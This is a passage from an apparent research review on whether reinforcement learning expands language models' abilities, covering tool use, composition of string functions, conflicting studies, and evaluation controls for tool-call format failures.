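The trained model with Python stays ahead of the text-only model at every number of attempts. On the Omni-MATH problems, it solved about 79 that the text-only model missed and missed about nine that the text-only model solved, a difference too large to be due to chance. Its lead shrinks as attempts increase, from 15 percentage points to seven on AIME 2024 and from 17 to ten on AIME 2025. Those final leads amount to only two and three problems.

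Python alone might account for most of this lead, but training might also account for a good deal of it, especially on problems that do not suit a program. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far standard computation could solve each Omni-MATH problem. Even on problems that mostly needed abstract insight, the trained model with Python led by about nine points at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu also found examples where the model used short programs to test a conjecture before proving it, so code can help with such problems too. Without pass@k for the untrained model with Python, nobody can tell how much of the lead came from Python and how much from training.

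A fair test of training would give Python to both the trained and untrained models, while testing the tool's effect would require running the same model with and without it. Zhai and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Databricks all gave the base model the same tools as the trained one, so access to information alone cannot explain the gaps they found. Training can still teach an agent to use a tool well, but that is a different claim from the theorem's.

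Using a tool more does not necessarily make a model more capable, though. In another experiment, Lin and Xu trained a model to run code earlier. Among correct solutions that used code, those that ran it sooner got a larger advantage in the training update. They adjusted the advantage directly because adding a bonus to the reward had made training collapse. The model's first program then appeared about 1,000 tokens into the response instead of about 4,000, and the model ran code an average of 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 barely changed. They did not report pass@k for this version, so it might still have solved problems that the other version never did, but there is no sign that the extra interaction made it more capable.

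### Combining skills the model already has

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with 25 functions that change a string of letters. For example, one removes adjacent repeated letters, and another puts quotation marks around every letter. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not have learned what they did in pretraining or guessed it from their names.

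Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions one at a time. They showed the model each function's definition, collected its correct worked answers, and fine-tuned it on these answers with the definitions removed. The fine-tuned model, which is the base model for what follows, then had to predict the output of nested functions, such as func_15(func_16(x)), from their names alone.

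The main run trained the base model with GRPO on problems with two nested functions, rewarding only correct final answers. One control used GRPO on single functions. Another used rejection fine-tuning (SFT on a model's own successful attempts) on the same two-function problems as the main run. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in this second stage of training.

| Functions nested | GRPO on single functions | Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | GRPO on pairs |
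|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 25% | 15% | 64% |
| 3 | near zero | at most 2.6% | 27% |
| 4 | near zero | – | about 15% |

The model learned to combine functions when it practiced on pairs of them, and the skill carried over to chains longer than any in its training. Practice on single functions did not teach this skill, even though the model reached about 90% accuracy on them.

The pass@k results are some of the clearest evidence for expansion in a single-turn task. On problems with one or two functions, the base model caught up with the trained model as attempts increased, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. But it fell further behind on longer chains of functions. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from four points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024 attempts.

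The model could learn the skill because the base model sometimes solved two-function problems, which gave GRPO successes to reinforce. The improvement then spread through shared weights to problems the base model almost never solved.

The trained model's accuracy falls faster on longer chains than it would if the steps were independent. Its 64% success rate on two functions corresponds to 80% per function, which would give 51% on three functions and 41% on four. The actual rates were 27% and about 15%. Perhaps the strings become harder to handle after several changes, or the model still loses track of long chains.

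Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the mistakes on problems that nested three functions. The base model ignored the nesting in more than half of its responses, for example by applying only one function, and misread the structure in more than a third. After GRPO training on pairs of functions, the model never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining failures came from getting an individual function wrong.

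Those mistakes suggest that the first stage of training may have caused part of the problem. The base model had just learned from thousands of tokens of worked answers about one function at a time, which could have taught it to expect one function per question. A few worked examples of nesting in the prompt would test this, and Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work that improved composition this way. In the rejection fine-tuning control, the model trained on examples of successful nesting but still ignored the nesting most of the time. This is evidence against a mere habit, which those examples should have broken, but the result is surprising and may mean that this version of fine-tuning was weak.

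They also tested transfer to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver writes an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. A model that had learned the basic skills for Countdown solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, with no Countdown problems included, it solved 35%. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely. The training apparently taught something more general than how to nest these particular functions.

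### When combining skills does not emerge

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports the opposite result from the same kind of experiment. It used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and arithmetic problems with unfamiliar symbols in place of numbers. After SFT on single problems, the model was trained with GRPO on chains of three to five problems, each using the previous answer, but it did not improve. When the SFT data also contained chains of two problems, GRPO substantially raised accuracy on the longer chains.

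Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that their result conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because training started with chains of different lengths. Yuan and colleagues started with two-part chains, which their base model sometimes solved, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of at least three parts. If every attempt at these longer chains failed, GRPO had nothing to reinforce. Training on two-part chains first, without any SFT examples of them, would test this explanation. Model size could also matter.

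Their main experiment suggests a limit on what models can discover through this kind of training. They taught models to solve the arithmetic problems by working forward, backward or either way, and then trained them with GRPO on longer problems. The model taught both methods learned to choose the right one for each problem, and its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. The model taught only the forward method stayed at about 11% on problems that require solving for an unknown. It never discovered the backward method, which would have solved nearly all of them.

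Most other studies agree that the training tasks must require models to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills rarely helped with problems that required combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills only if they already have each one.

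How far a model can go from there varies. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems in pairs for training and tested models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 69.4% accuracy when trained on the pairs and 40.3% when trained on the original problems. The model trained on the original problems already solved many of the chains, so the whole gain could be sharpening. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) gives stronger support for expansion. It used a small artificial language, and the researchers knew everything in the pretraining data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

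All of these experiments are single-turn, so a model can learn composition without an environment. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier single-turn studies found no expansion because they used problems the base models could already solve with enough attempts. If they are right, agents may differ from single-turn models mainly because agents' tasks more often require new combinations of skills, such as using the result of one search to write the next. The bridge questions that Zhai and colleagues' agent learned to answer fit this description, since the base model found the linking name but failed to use it properly.

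Researchers could test this by giving a model the same nested problems in two forms. In one, the model works out every function itself in a single response. In the other, it calls each function as a tool and receives the result. If training lets the model solve as many new problems in one form as in the other, the gain comes from the need to combine skills, and interaction adds nothing. If the gain is larger with tools, even on problems that were equally hard for the base model in both forms, interaction probably contributes.

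### Failing at the interface instead of the task

A base model may be able to solve a problem and still fail the task because it writes a tool call incorrectly, stops at the wrong time, or never submits its answer. Software agents had already fixed the issue in about a quarter of the attempts that ended without a submission. Reinforcement learning can correct these mistakes, and the result will look like an expansion of the model's abilities if the evaluator counts only completed tasks.

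These failures compound as well. Suppose a model always chooses the right action but writes a valid tool call only 70% of the time, and an invalid call ends the attempt. On a task with 20 calls, it succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, so there is a 90% chance that all of 128 attempts fail. Training that taught the model only to write valid calls would let it solve the task nearly every time, even though it had appeared unable to solve it before.

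The easiest control is to give the base model a better prompt and run it in a program that tolerates more errors. The prompt should state the exact format for calls, the number of turns left and that the model must submit an answer before they run out. The program can repair obvious slips, such as a missing bracket, or return a clear error message instead of ending the attempt. It can also prompt for a final answer at the turn limit and grade whatever the agent has produced. The trained model should get the same changes, because they might help it too.

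If the base model still makes format errors, evaluators can add a few complete examples to the prompt. Sinha and colleagues used examples to show their models the required answer format, then checked that format errors were not the main reason for failure. For agents, the examples should come from unrelated tasks and show only how to call a tool, read its result and submit. An example that shows a clever search strategy would also teach part of the task.

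For models that don't follow a format reliably even with examples, light SFT is a better control. A few hundred trajectories on trivial tasks, such as opening a named file and submitting its first line, should be enough. To avoid teaching a strategy, the evaluator can train only on the tokens for the call format and the submission, not on the content of the calls. The evaluator then compares the reinforcement-trained agent with both this checkpoint and the original base model.

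Light SFT can also do harm. In the HotpotQA experiment, SFT on template trajectories made the agent's searches much more repetitive. A format-only checkpoint with the same problem would be an unfairly weak baseline. The evaluator should check that the checkpoint's actions are as varied as they were before SFT, and keep the prompted base model in the comparison in case it does better.

Another control uses reinforcement learning but rewards the agent only for making valid calls and submitting an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. If this agent solves as many tasks as the one rewarded for correct answers, learning the protocol could explain the gain. But this reward might also bring out other useful habits from pretraining, as rewards unrelated to correctness did in work cited by Krishnamurthy and colleagues. A match would therefore show that the agent did not need rewards for correct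 answers, but not that it learned only the protocol.
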